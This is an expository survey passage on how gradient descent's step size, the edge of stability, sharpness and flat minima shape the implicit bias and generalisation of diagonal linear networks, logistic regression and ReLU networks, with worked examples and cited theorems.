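The step size can change test error only if the exact fits compute different functions. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues, 2026) studies one of the simplest models with this property, a diagonal linear network whose two layers share their weights. With two input features, it predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where β₁ = w₁² and β₂ = w₂². If the only training example has input (2, 1) and target 1, the model fits it exactly whenever 2β₁ + β₂ = 1.

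The gradient with respect to each w is proportional to w itself, so small weights grow exponentially. With r again the error, the flow is

dw₁/dt = −4rw₁ and dw₂/dt = −2rw₂

The logarithm of w₁ changes twice as fast as that of w₂, so the ratio w₂²/w₁ stays constant, and it equals α if both weights start at α. Combining w₂² = αw₁ with the condition for an exact fit gives the endpoint, which is β = (0.466, 0.068) for α = 0.1 and (0.496, 0.007) for α = 0.01. As α shrinks, the endpoint approaches (0.5, 0). This has the smallest ℓ1 norm (sum of absolute values) of all exact fits, because a unit of β₁ contributes twice as much to the output as a unit of β₂. This is an example of the flow's bias towards sparse solutions in diagonal linear networks, described earlier.

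At an exact fit, the sharpness is 4(x₁²β₁ + x₂²β₂), which is 16β₁ + 4β₂ here. The solution with the smallest norm has a sharpness of 8. The flattest solution, (0, 1), has a sharpness of 4 and twice the norm. Matveev and colleagues prove that this conflict is general for one example with positive inputs, because the norm is smallest with all the weight on the largest input and the sharpness is lowest with all of it on the smallest. The conflict did not arise in the two-weight product, where the squared norm equalled the sharpness.

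The stability threshold now affects the predictions. Steps between 0.25 and 0.5 rule out the solution with the smallest norm, because 2/η is below 8, but still allow the flattest one. Finite steps also break the conserved ratio, in a consistent direction. Each step multiplies w₂²/w₁ by

(1 − 2ηr)² / (1 − 4ηr) = 1 + 4η²r² / (1 − 4ηr)

which exceeds 1 unless the prediction is too high by more than 1/(4η). Weight therefore moves gradually from the first feature to the second, towards flatter solutions. A run from (0.1, 0.1) at η = 0.4 oscillates while this happens and settles at β = (0.11, 0.78), with a sharpness of 4.9, just below the threshold of 5.

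To measure the effect on new data, Matveev and colleagues assume a true rule, y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, in which the features and the noise are independent standard normal variables. The expected test loss is then

½[(β₁ − 1)² + (β₂ − 1)² + 1]

This gives the following values for the example:

| Solution | β₁, β₂ | Sharpness | Largest stable step size | Expected test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm | 0.5, 0 | 8 | 0.25 | 1.125 |
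| Flow from (0.1, 0.1) | 0.47, 0.07 | 7.7 | 0.26 | 1.08 |
| Lowest test loss | 0.2, 0.6 | 5.6 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Gradient descent at η = 0.4 | 0.11, 0.78 | 4.9 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Flattest | 0, 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

Neither extreme has the lowest test loss, because each gives all its weight to one feature while the true rule uses both equally. The norm and sharpness of a solution depend on the training input and give no information about the rule that produced the labels. As the step size rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the stability threshold moves the allowed solutions past the best one, so test loss first falls and then rises. The training label includes unlucky noise, since the true rule gives 3 for this input, but if the label were 3, the true rule, (1, 1), would lie between the extremes, (1.5, 0) and (0, 3).

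Whether the smallest-norm or the flattest solution generalises worse depends on the data. In Matveev and colleagues' example, with input (0.5, 3) and target 1, the expected test loss is 1.22 for the smallest-norm solution, 1.5 for the flattest and 0.84 for the best fit. Gradient descent diverged at many step sizes for which stable solutions still existed, so no run got near the flattest solution. Every run that converged beyond the critical step size did better than the smallest-norm solution. A sweep over step sizes could therefore wrongly suggest that flatter is always better, because the runs that would have contradicted this diverged.

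The conclusion would reverse if the true rule were sparse. If y depends only on the first feature, with a weight of 0.5, gradient flow from a tiny initialisation recovers the rule almost exactly, while gradient descent with any step size above 0.25 moves away from it. Matveev and colleagues extend this contrast to many Gaussian examples, where the sharpness of an exact fit is proportional, up to constant factors, to its largest effective weight. Small steps therefore favour solutions with a few large weights, and large steps favour solutions that spread the weight evenly.

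### An exact formula that depends on the path

Even and colleagues proved in 2023 which solution gradient descent reaches in a closely related model, whereas stability arguments only exclude solutions. Their model is a diagonal network with separate layers u and v, where β = uv for each feature, and training starts from u = √2·α and v = 0. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant for each feature and ends at the exact fit that minimises a function determined by α. This function behaves like the ℓ1 norm when α is small and like the sum of squares when α is large.

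Gradient descent breaks this conservation law as it does in the two-weight product. If z is the step size times the gradient of the loss with respect to β, each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − z². Even and colleagues proved that a run that converges still minimises a function of the same kind, but the starting scale α² shrinks by a separate factor for each feature and the function's centre moves away from zero. Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, write these two changes as sums over the steps of the run. The "Gain" sums −log|1 − z²| and sets the scale, and the "Drift" sums log|(1 + z)/(1 − z)| − 2z and sets the shift of the centre.

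Early in training, when the gradients keep the same sign, the Gain and the Drift both grow. Once the run oscillates at the edge of stability, the Gain keeps growing but the Drift does not. For example, a step with z = 0.5 adds 0.29 to the Gain and 0.10 to the Drift. If the next step has z = −0.5, the Gain rises by another 0.29 and the Drift returns to its value before the two steps.

A larger Gain on a feature increases the penalty on that feature's weight. If the features that matter in a sparse solution also have the largest gradients, large steps penalise those features, and training ends at a denser solution. The Drift can cancel or reinforce this effect, depending on its direction. Sanyal and colleagues show a small sparse problem in which a step size of 0.3 gives a sparser solution than 0.4, at which training reaches the edge of stability. They also modify gradient descent to redistribute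 the Gain between features, and this version recovers sparse solutions at step sizes where ordinary gradient descent fails.

The theorem for gradient flow therefore keeps the same form, but its constants now depend on every gradient along the run, so we can no longer read the bias directly from the starting weights. The formula also assumes that the run converges, which Even and colleagues guarantee only for step sizes too small to reach the edge of stability.

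### Logistic regression with large steps

Logistic regression on separable data has no solution at finite weights, unlike the first two models, where the curvature at the solution limits η. Let zᵢ be the i-th input multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, so that the weights w classify the example correctly when its margin w·zᵢ is positive. The loss is the average of log(1 + exp(−w·zᵢ)). Under gradient flow or small steps, the direction of w converges to the maximum-margin direction, as described in the first section.

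If no input is longer than 1, the curvature is at most 1/4, and the descent lemma guarantees that the loss falls for step sizes below 8. Larger steps can raise the loss, but they do not cause divergence. The gradient is an average of the vectors −zᵢ with positive coefficients, so every update moves w forward along any separating direction, even if it overshoots in other directions. The curvature also falls with the loss, and Wu and colleagues note in their tutorial that the sharpness never exceeds the loss. Once the loss is below 1/η, the sharpness is below half the stability threshold, and the loss falls at every later step. On a quadratic, the curvature is the same everywhere, so gradient descent with too large a step cannot reach a flatter region where that step is stable.

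Two examples with z₁ = (0.1, 0.9) and z₂ = (0.1, −0.5) show both phases. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). When η = 100 and the weights start at zero, the second weight swings between about 30 and −15 in the first steps, so one example is classified correctly and the other wrongly. The loss climbs from 0.69 to 7.1 at step 6 and rises for the last time at step 9. It then falls to 0.40 at step 10, 0.10 at step 11 and 0.008 at step 15. At step 15, w is (51.2, 1.9), about 2 degrees from the maximum-margin direction.

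Fifteen steps of this size cover 1,500 units of time, when the flow's loss is still about 0.07. The flow needs roughly 12,000 units to reach 0.008, or about 1,500 steps of size 8. Gradient descent is ahead of the flow at equal times because each overshoot misclassifies an example, which then contributes a gradient of nearly full strength. Each step with a misclassified example adds 5 to the first weight, the one that matters.

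The tutorial summarises two general results on the gain in speed. First, after the unstable phase, the loss falls at least as fast as 1/(ηt), up to logarithmic factors, where t counts the steps since the phase ended. This is the flow's rate in elapsed time. Second, the unstable phase lasts at most a number of steps proportional to η. Choosing η in proportion to the total number of steps T therefore gives a final loss of about 1/T². For some datasets, any step size that keeps the loss falling throughout leaves it at no less than a constant times 1/T after T steps.

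Two papers from October 2026 show that the unstable phase is much shorter than this bound suggests. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, prove that it lasts at most a constant times a power of log η, where the power depends only on the margin and the number of independent directions in the data. Setting η = 1/ε brings the loss to ε in a number of steps that grows only as a power of log(1/ε). Their result applies above a minimum step size and leaves open what happens between that size and the descent lemma's limit.

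Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, find the exact worst-case growth. For n examples in d dimensions and a sufficiently small margin, the worst case is proportional to

(log η)^min(n−2, d−2)

The length of the unstable phase does not depend on the step size η, once η is large, if there are only two examples or two dimensions. With three examples in three dimensions, squaring η doubles the worst-case length. This disproves Crawshaw and Liu's conjecture, based on experiments, that the length is independent of η in every dimension. The delay comes from examples that the current weights classify confidently. Such an example contributes almost nothing to the gradient, but updates driven by the other examples keep changing its margin and can eventually make its contribution significant again. Each extra example and dimension allows one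 more level of this alternation.

Some datasets have no unstable phase. Gong and Li show that if the dataset's margin is at least 1/√2, no two of the vectors zᵢ have a negative inner product. Every step then raises or preserves each example's margin, so the loss falls at any step size.

### The direction reached, and its limits

In logistic regression, the weights under gradient descent converge to the same direction as under gradient flow, even with large steps. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, prove that with any constant step size η the weights grow without limit along the maximum-margin direction, while their component perpendicular to it converges to a fixed vector. According to Gong and Li, the proof requires non-degenerate data, and its constants grow exponentially with η, so it does not give a useful estimate of how long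 a run with very large steps takes to get close to that direction.

Gradient flow has the same limiting direction on the exponential loss, exp(−w·zᵢ), as on the logistic loss, but Wu, Braverman and Lee show that gradient descent on the exponential loss can diverge at large steps. Each example's gradient is zᵢ times a coefficient, whose size is at most 1 for the logistic loss but exp(−w·zᵢ) for the exponential loss. At step 2 of the example above, one margin was −12, so the exponential loss would have produced a coefficient of about 200,000 and an even larger overshoot at the next step.

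Whether the data are separable also matters. Gong and Li cite work by Meng and colleagues showing that when no flat boundary can separate the data, gradient descent with large steps can cycle forever instead of reaching the minimum. A penalty on the weights brings back a limit on the step size, since it moves the minimum from infinity to a finite point. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) adds the penalty ½λ‖w‖² and shows that, under further assumptions on the data, gradient descent diverges from almost every starting point if the step size exceeds about 1/(λ log(1/λ)). When λ is small enough, large step sizes below that limit cut the number of steps needed for a given accuracy from about 1/λ to about 1/√λ, the same improvement as Nesterov's momentum method.

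### Stopping before convergence

The maximum-margin theorem describes the limit of infinite training, and the solution in that limit can generalise poorly whatever the step size. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies Gaussian inputs with labels drawn at random from a true logistic model, so even the true model misclassifies a fixed share of new examples. Because there are more dimensions than training examples, the training set is separable, and gradient descent eventually fits all of its labels, including the noisy ones.

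As training continues, w keeps growing while its direction settles. The predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1, although the true probabilities lie strictly between them, and the loss on each misclassified new example grows in proportion to the length of w. The expected test loss therefore goes to infinity as the training loss goes to zero. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues prove that if gradient descent with small steps is stopped at a well-chosen time, its test loss instead approaches the lowest possible value as the number of training examples grows, and its predicted probabilities approach the true ones.

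The share of misclassified examples does not depend on the length of w, so this comparison is fairer to the fully trained model. For a class of problems in which few features matter, any classifier that fits every training label exceeds the lowest possible error rate by at least a constant times 1/√(log n), where n is the number of examples. Halving this lower bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand examples to a trillion. Early stopping can reach a small excess error with only a polynomial number of examples. No choice of step size can avoid the lower bound without leaving some training labels unfitted.

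A short argument about the flow explains why stopping helps. The proof of the flow's convergence rate on a convex loss, given in the first section, drops a term for the final distance from the reference point ν. Keeping it, for a flow that starts at zero, gives

L(w(t)) + ‖w(t) − ν‖²/2t ≤ L(ν) + ‖ν‖²/2t

If training stops when the loss equals L(ν), the distance from w(t) to ν is at most the length of ν. The stopped weights therefore fit the data as well as ν does and are at most twice as long. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues prove the same inequality for gradient descent with small steps, with ηt in place of t, where t now counts steps. They also compare the stopped weights with those that minimise the loss plus the penalty ½λ‖w‖², for λ = 1/(ηt). The angle between the two weight vectors is at most 45 degrees, and their lengths are within a factor of 3.5 of each other. Training for longer therefore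 has roughly the same effect as weakening a penalty on large weights.

The stopping time in these theorems depends on the true model, so the theorems describe the best possible choice but give no rule for finding it. In this problem, the flow at a suitable finite time is a better guide to good training than the flow at infinite time, even though the limiting direction is the flow's most robust prediction.

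### How far the models speak for deep networks

Some of the mechanisms carry over directly. Deep networks also multiply weights across layers. In a linear network, each step of gradient descent changes the difference Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ − WⱼWⱼᵀ, which the flow conserves, by

η²(Gⱼ₊₁ᵀGⱼ₊₁ − GⱼGⱼᵀ)

where Gⱼ is the gradient with respect to Wⱼ. Over a fixed time, the total change is of order η, as it is for two weights. With full matrices, however, the imbalance need not shrink at every step.

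Step size can also determine whether a network learns a useful feature. Ahn and colleagues (2023) analysed simplified two-layer ReLU networks and found a sharp critical step size below which the network fails to learn threshold neurons, units with a non-zero bias that respond only when their input passes some level. Their analysis includes losses that depend only on a product ab and are smallest when it is zero. For these losses, as Beneventano and Woodworth summarise the result, the final value of |a² − b²| is approximately the smaller of its initial value and 2/η. Gradient flow's prediction therefore holds up to a critical step size, beyond which the stability threshold 2/η determines the final value. Threshold neurons suit many tasks, so the flow would miss a benefit of large steps here, but the result concerns networks with a very specific structure.

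In other respects the models differ from deep networks. Along the flow's path from (4, 0.1), the sharpness rises by less than 1 per cent, whereas in Cohen and colleagues' image classifiers it rose several hundredfold. The oscillations in all three models die out because nothing keeps pushing the sharpness back up. In a deep network, progressive sharpening can hold training at the edge of stability for most of a run, so the final solution depends on a long balance between forces raising and lowering the sharpness, which these models lack. Cai and colleagues, cited by Gong and Li, have extended the logistic analysis to two-layer networks. In their tutorial, Wu and colleagues still list as open questions which property of a loss permits large steps and how such steps affect the features that a network learns early in training.

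The test errors also depend on true rules that the researchers chose. The squared-weight and logistic models disprove the claim that the smallest norm, the lowest sharpness or the largest margin always generalises best, since one counterexample is enough, but they cannot show how often each bias helps on real data. Matveev and colleagues find a similar conflict between norm and sharpness in trained networks, which makes the one-example model more relevant. However, its best step size of 0.36 follows from the chosen input, label and true rule, and is not an estimate of the best step size for any other model.

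## Theorems linking large steps, flat minima and test error

In the squared-weight model, a large step size can change the error on new data, but that model has only one training example. Minima stability theory starts from the same stability threshold and covers networks with many units and many noisy examples. If every function a network computes at a minimum with sharpness of at most 2/η is simple, a large step rules out the complicated functions that fit noise.

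### Why low sharpness limits bending

*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) develops this argument for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single number x as input. Each unit adds v·max(wx + b, 0) to the output, so the network computes a curve made of straight pieces. A unit changes the slope of the curve by |vw| at its kink, the point where wx + b = 0. The sum of these changes, ∫|f″(x)|dx, is the curve's total bending. A curve that passes through noisy points has to bend back and forth at most of them, so it bends much more than a smooth trend does.

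When the network fits the data exactly, the Hessian of the squared loss is the average over the training examples of ∇f∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is at least the squared length of the average ∇f. Suppose that a unit is active on a share P of the examples. Its part of the average ∇f then has these sizes:

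- P|w|A for the weight v, where A is the mean distance of the active examples from the kink
- P|v|B for w and b together, where B = √(1 + m²) and m is the mean input of the active examples

Since a² + b² ≥ 2ab, the unit adds at least 2|vw|P²AB to the squared length, and the network's output bias adds 1. Summing over the units gives a lower limit on the sharpness S:

S ≥ 1 + 2∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx

Here g(x) is the smaller of two values of P²AB, one for the examples to the right of x and one for those to the left. Mulayoff and colleagues used this inequality in 2021 for networks that fit the data exactly.

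Noisy labels call for a version that allows errors, because the best solution then does not fit every label. The Hessian gains a second term proportional to the errors, and Qiao and colleagues show that it can lower the sharpness by at most 2x_max√(2L), where L is the training loss and x_max, which they take to be at least 1, bounds the size of the inputs. Setting S ≤ 2/η gives

∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + x_max√(2L)

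The number of units does not appear in the inequality, so adding units does not weaken the limit. The inequality also holds at points that are not minima, if the loss is twice differentiable there. It therefore covers runs at the edge of stability, if a slightly smaller η is used in the inequality to allow for sharpness just above the threshold.

For gradient flow, the right-hand side is infinite, because the flow has no stability threshold. But the first inequality depends only on the sharpness of the solution, whichever algorithm found it. If the flow happens to end at a solution with low sharpness, the learned curve also bends little. Unlike large steps, the flow does not guarantee low sharpness in advance.

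### Noisy labels and error rates

Suppose that the true function is zero, the n inputs are evenly spaced, and the labels are pure noise with standard deviation σ. Neighbouring inputs are about 1/n apart and their labels differ by about σ, so a curve through all the points has slopes of about σn. The slope changes by about that much at nearly every one of the n points, which makes the total bending about σn². Qiao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the weighted bending of any exact fit is also at least of order σn². Gradient descent therefore cannot settle at an exact fit unless η is of order 1/n² or smaller, however many units the network has.

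A curve that fits every noisy label exactly differs from the true curve at each training input by the noise in that label. Its mean squared error against the true curve at those inputs therefore stays near the noise variance σ², however many examples there are. Gradient flow has this error if it runs until it fits every label. Gradient descent with a fixed step size cannot settle on such a fit once the number of examples n is large enough.

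The solutions that remain after ruling out exact fits may still predict poorly, so Qiao and colleagues first bound the generalisation gap, the difference between the training loss and the expected loss on new data. They assume that the labels and the network's outputs are bounded and that the examples are drawn independently from a single, arbitrary distribution. They also compare the losses only on an interval where g stays above a fixed positive constant, such as the middle two-thirds of the range for uniformly distributed inputs. Up to logarithmic factors, the gap is then at most of order n^(−2/5), multiplied by a factor that grows roughly as η^(−1/5) as the step shrinks.

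The proof counts the curves that satisfy the bending limit and are distinguishable at precision ε. The logarithm of their number is about ε^(−1/2), so the training loss estimates the expected loss for all of them at once with an error of about ε^(−1/4)n^(−1/2). Adding ε to this error and choosing ε to minimise the sum gives an error of about n^(−2/5).

A small gap does not mean a small error, since a straight line can fit the training data and new data equally badly. To bound the error itself, Qiao and colleagues add three conditions:

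- The true function's bending is within the range that the step size allows.
- The network's weights are bounded.
- The trained network fits the noisy training labels at least as well as the true function does, both overall and within the interval.

The mean squared distance from the true function, measured at the training inputs in the interval, is then at most of order n^(−4/5), again up to logarithmic factors. No method can achieve a better rate in the worst case over functions with bounded bending.

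Kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of fixed features, have slower rates. They include very wide networks whose hidden units barely change during training. Qiao and colleagues give n^(−2/3) as the best worst-case rate for these methods. The later tutorial by Wu and colleagues gives n^(−3/4), which agrees with the classical result for this class of functions. With the n^(−3/4) rate, the advantage over kernel methods at a million examples is a factor of two, ignoring constants.

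The error bound contains the factor η^(−2/5), so it tightens as the step grows. But if the step is too large, the limit on bending excludes the true function, and the network can no longer fit the data as well as that function does. The best step size therefore depends on how much the unknown function bends.

The third condition has the weakest support. It held across a wide range of step sizes in Qiao and colleagues' experiments, but they do not prove that gradient descent reaches solutions that satisfy it. Their theorems apply to any solution with low enough sharpness, regardless of how training reached it.

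### Fitting 30 noisy points

In their tutorial, Wu and colleagues demonstrate the effect by fitting 30 noisy points with a network of 1,000 ReLU units, far more than it needs to pass through every point. They train on squared loss without regularisation, at step sizes of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.01. Larger steps produce curves with fewer straight pieces. The leading part of the bending limit, 1/η − ½, is 1.5 at the largest step, 4.5 at 0.2 and 99.5 at 0.01.

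Qiao and colleagues' own version uses 100 units and 30 evenly spaced inputs from −0.5 to 0.5. The true function is a tent with slopes 2 and −2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A curve through all 30 noisy points typically has a weighted bending of about 14. By the inequality, its sharpness is then at least 28, so gradient descent cannot settle there with a step above about 0.07. The tent has a weighted bending of about 0.26, which is low enough for every step size in the demonstration.

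The results match this calculation. At η = 0.4 the fitted curve is simple, and at η = 0.01 it begins to fit the noise. The measured sharpness stays close to 2/η. The error against the true function is U-shaped in the step size, because small steps give curves that fit the noise and the largest steps give curves that are too simple.

Most of the kinks at large step sizes lie outside the range of the data, in one case beyond x = −800. A unit with such a kink is either switched off or linear for every training input, so it adds no bending where the theorem measures it. Wu and colleagues warn that these units may switch on for unusual inputs and make the network less robust. The error bounds do not cover inputs outside the training range.

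### Edges, high dimensions and the shape of the data

The weight g is small near the edges of the data, so a stable network can bend sharply there. For inputs distributed evenly between −1 and 1, g is about 0.14 at the centre, 0.006 at 2/3 and 0.0002 at 0.9, so a kink at 0.9 raises the lower limit on sharpness about 800 times less than the same kink at the centre. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) removes the restriction to an inner interval and finds much slower rates. For one input, its upper bound on the error over the whole range is n^(−4/11), and it proves that no method can guarantee better than n^(−1/2) for the functions that the limit allows.

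With more input dimensions, most of the data lies near the edge. In a ten-dimensional ball of radius 1, 65 per cent of the volume is within 0.1 of the surface. Each unit is now active on one side of a flat boundary. For inputs distributed evenly in a d-dimensional ball, the weight on a boundary at distance t from the centre shrinks in proportion to (1 − t)^(d+2). In ten dimensions, moving a boundary from the centre to halfway out reduces its weight by a factor of about 4,000.

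Liang and colleagues prove that the generalisation gap still vanishes as n grows, at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)). They also prove that for some data distributions the worst stable solution has a gap of at least order n^(−2/(d+1)). Halving this lower bound takes 45 times as many examples in ten dimensions and 47 million times as many in fifty. This exponential growth with dimension is known as the curse of dimensionality. Networks with small weights avoid it, because their gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so 16 times as many examples halve this upper bound.

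Low sharpness does not prevent overfitting here because a unit that is active on very few examples has little effect on the Hessian, even when its weights are large. In high dimensions, a unit's boundary can separate a few examples from the rest in a vast number of directions. Liang and colleagues call the result neural shattering, and observed it when they trained a network with 2,048 units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. At η = 0.9, the sharpness oscillated around 2/η and each unit ended up with large weights and active on at most about 10 per cent of the data. The mean squared error was 1.105, about the variance of the noise, so the network had fitted the noise. With η = 0.01 and weight decay, the error was 0.055 and the units stayed active.

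That comparison changed the step size and the weight decay together, so it shows that large steps do not replace weight decay, but it does not show how small steps alone would have performed. Their experiments in one to five dimensions have the same limitation. In five dimensions without weight decay, ten times as much data cut the error by only about 20 per cent. With weight decay and smaller steps, it cut the error by more than two-thirds. Wu and colleagues add that shattering also disappears if the hidden units have no bias, because every boundary then passes through the origin and leaves about half of a symmetric dataset on each side.

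Real inputs rarely fill a ball evenly. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) considers data that lie in a mixture of m-dimensional balls inside a space of many more dimensions. For such data, the generalisation gap of every stable solution shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), up to logarithmic factors, so the rate depends on m and not on the dimension of the surrounding space. For m = 2 the rate is n^(−1/8), which is slow, but it would be far slower if the data filled a hundred dimensions.

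They also move the data towards the surface of a sphere, and the guarantee weakens as the data approach it. When all the data lie on the sphere, some networks fit every label and still satisfy the stability condition. A plane can separate any one point on a sphere from the others, so a unit can be active on a single example. Each of its weights then affects one of the n predictions, and the curvature in that direction is only of order 1/n. A point deep inside a cloud of data has many examples on both sides of every plane through it, so any unit that bends the function there must be active on many examples. The same step size can therefore prevent a network from memorising one dataset but not another.

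### Logistic loss

With squared loss, exact fits to noisy labels on a line are sharp. With logistic loss they can be as flat as one likes, because confident predictions flatten the loss. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, take n evenly spaced inputs with any labels at all. They construct a network that classifies every example correctly with margin γ and has a sharpness of at most order

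(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ)

The factor n² still reflects the bending, but the exponential outweighs it. For 30 examples and a margin of 20, the expression is about 0.00004. Such a network passes the stability test at any ordinary step size, although it makes confident errors on new examples wherever it has fitted a noisy label.

Qiao and Wang prove a weaker guarantee, a nearly optimal error rate between the outermost inputs at which the true probabilities are not close to 0 or 1. The proof assumes that the trained network fits the data as well as the true rule does and that its excess error already shrinks as n grows, which bounded weights can ensure. The step size therefore improves a solution that something else has kept from overfitting badly.

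### Flat minima in convex problems and matrix recovery

Similar failures occur outside ReLU networks. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) finds them in stochastic convex optimisation, where each example's loss is convex in the parameters and the aim is to minimise the expected loss on new examples. The paper uses a very strict notion of flatness, which requires the loss to be exactly zero everywhere within some radius ρ of the minimum. In one of its problems, a flat minimum of the training loss has an expected loss that stays above a fixed constant, while a sharp minimum of the same training loss generalises optimally.

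Algorithms that seek flat minima can find solutions that generalise badly. Schliserman and colleagues analyse a method that, at every step, finds the point with the highest loss within a distance r of the current weights and uses the gradient there. It converges to a flat minimum, but if r is slightly greater than ρ, that minimum's expected loss can remain large. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a more popular version that needs less computation, can even converge to a sharp minimum that generalises badly. Ordinary gradient descent, with a step of one divided by the greatest curvature, generalises optimally on the same class of problems. That step is half the stability threshold, so these runs never reach the edge of stability. These are worst-case constructions, and they do not show how often flat minima generalise badly in practice.

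Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) prove in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* that, given enough random measurements of a low-rank matrix, the flattest solutions recover it with high probability. The unknown matrix M has small rank r, and each of the m measurements is a random weighted sum of its entries. The model is a product LRᵀ, a two-layer linear network, which may have far more parameters than there are measurements. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, rescaled if M is not square. If m is at least a constant times r times the larger dimension of M, then with high probability every flattest exact fit equals M. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5, which has a million entries, that is a constant times 5,000 measurements.

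If the measurements cover every entry of M, the rescaled trace at an exact fit is 2(‖L‖² + ‖R‖²), so the flattest solution is also the one with the smallest norm. With random measurements the two differ slightly, because the flattest solutions minimise a reweighted version of the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The weights are nearly equal when there are enough measurements. Statisticians already knew that minimising the nuclear norm recovers low-rank matrices. Ding and colleagues prove exact recovery for several related problems, including a two-layer network with squared activations. For matrix completion, where the data are a random subset of the entries, they prove only approximate recovery, although their experiments suggest exact recovery.

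These theorems are about the flattest solution, but a step size only rules out solutions above a certain sharpness. In the two-weight product, gradient descent ended at a flatter point than gradient flow did, but almost never at the flattest one. The flattest solution's success also depends on the ground truth having low rank, which flatness favours in this model.

This match can fail in deeper networks. Wu and colleagues explain that in a diagonal linear network with k layers, the flattest solutions minimise roughly the sum of |β|^(2−2/k) over the effective weights β. For k = 2 this is the ℓ1 norm, but as k grows it approaches the sum of squares, which favours dense solutions and recovers a sparse truth poorly. Weight decay, by contrast, favours sparser solutions in deeper networks.

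### Runs that keep moving

A run at the edge of stability may never settle at a single point. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) therefore give an upper bound on the largest generalisation gap over the set of weights that a run keeps visiting, assuming that this set is bounded. At the edge, small displacements of the weights grow in some directions and shrink in others. Tuci and colleagues combine the rates of growth and shrinkage into a "sharpness dimension", which estimates the effective dimension of the set. The bound increases with this dimension and depends on all the eigenvalues, so two solutions with the same largest eigenvalue can have different bounds.

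### Generalisation bounds for gradient flow

Gradient flow has guarantees of its own, which do not involve flatness. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* starts from the chain rule. While the weights θ(t) follow the flow, the loss ℓ(z) on any example z, seen or unseen, changes at the rate −(1/n)Σ∇ℓ(z)·∇ℓ(zᵢ), where the sum runs over the training examples zᵢ. Integrating up to time T gives

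ℓ(z) at time T = ℓ(z) at time 0 − (1/n) Σ K(z, zᵢ)

where K(z, z′) is the integral of ∇ℓ(z)·∇ℓ(z′) along the path. K measures how similarly two examples pull on the weights during training. The trained network's loss is thus a kernel method's prediction, with a kernel that training itself has shaped, and classical bounds for kernel methods become available. Their leading term has the form

√(D·M/n)

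up to a constant. Here D is the fall in the training loss, and M is the integral of ‖∇ℓ(zᵢ)‖² along the path, averaged over the training examples. A run that needs large gradients for a long time to fit each example, as it might for noisy labels, gets a worse bound.

The kernel depends on the training set, so the proof has to show that another sample from the same distribution would give nearly the same kernel. It uses the limits, described earlier, on how far two flows separate when their datasets differ in one example. For a non-convex loss with curvature at most β, the resulting bound on the variation grows like e^(βT)/√n, which is small only when T is well below (log n)/(2β). With β = 100 and 50,000 examples, that threshold is about 0.05 units of time, or five steps of size 0.01. Despite this, the leading term correlated well with the measured gap for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. That run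 used stochastic gradient descent and a ReLU network, both outside the theorem's assumptions.

The stability bounds and the flow bound need quite different things:

| | Stability bounds for ReLU networks | Bound for gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions covered | All those with sharpness at most 2/η | The one that the flow reaches at time T from a given start |
| Loss | Squared error, or logistic with extra conditions | Between 0 and 1, with bounded slope and curvature in the weights |
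| Network | One hidden layer | Any network that meets the conditions on the loss |
| Data | Bounded, with a rate that depends on their shape | Independent draws from any distribution |
| Quantity to measure | Step size and training loss | Gradients along the whole path |
| Effect of longer training | None | Looser guarantee |

Below the critical step size, gradient descent usually ends close to the flow's solution, so a bound on the flow's test loss nearly carries over. The stability bound also applies, but the run's sharpness is below 2/η, so substituting the measured sharpness gives a tighter bound. Above the critical step size, gradient descent leaves the flow's path, so the flow bound no longer applies to it. The stability bound still holds, but an upper bound on the error of one solution does not show that the flow's solution is worse. The one-dimensional example with noisy labels does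 show that the flow's solution is worse, because the error of an exact fit in that example cannot fall below the noise.

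## Experiments that vary the step size and measure test error

Experiments that vary the step size show directly which value does best on a real task, whereas generalisation bounds only limit how large the test error can be. In the cleanest version, researchers train the same network several times on the full training set, starting from the same initial weights and changing only the step size η, and compare the trained networks on new data.

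### The early claim that large steps generalise better

In minibatch training of image classifiers, practitioners usually started with a large step size and cut it when progress stalled, a practice called annealing. *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019) compared initial step sizes of 0.1 and 0.01 on a WideResNet, a wide version of the ResNet classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay. For the first 60 passes through the data, the small-step network did better on both training and validation images. After the first cut in step size, the network that started with the larger step size overtook it on validation images.

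Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the order in which networks learn patterns. They construct a dataset with two kinds of pattern. The first kind follows a simple rule but is noisy, so learning it accurately takes many examples. The second kind follows a complicated rule but has almost no noise, so a few examples are enough. A fifth of the examples contain only the noisy pattern, a fifth only the clean one, and the rest contain both.

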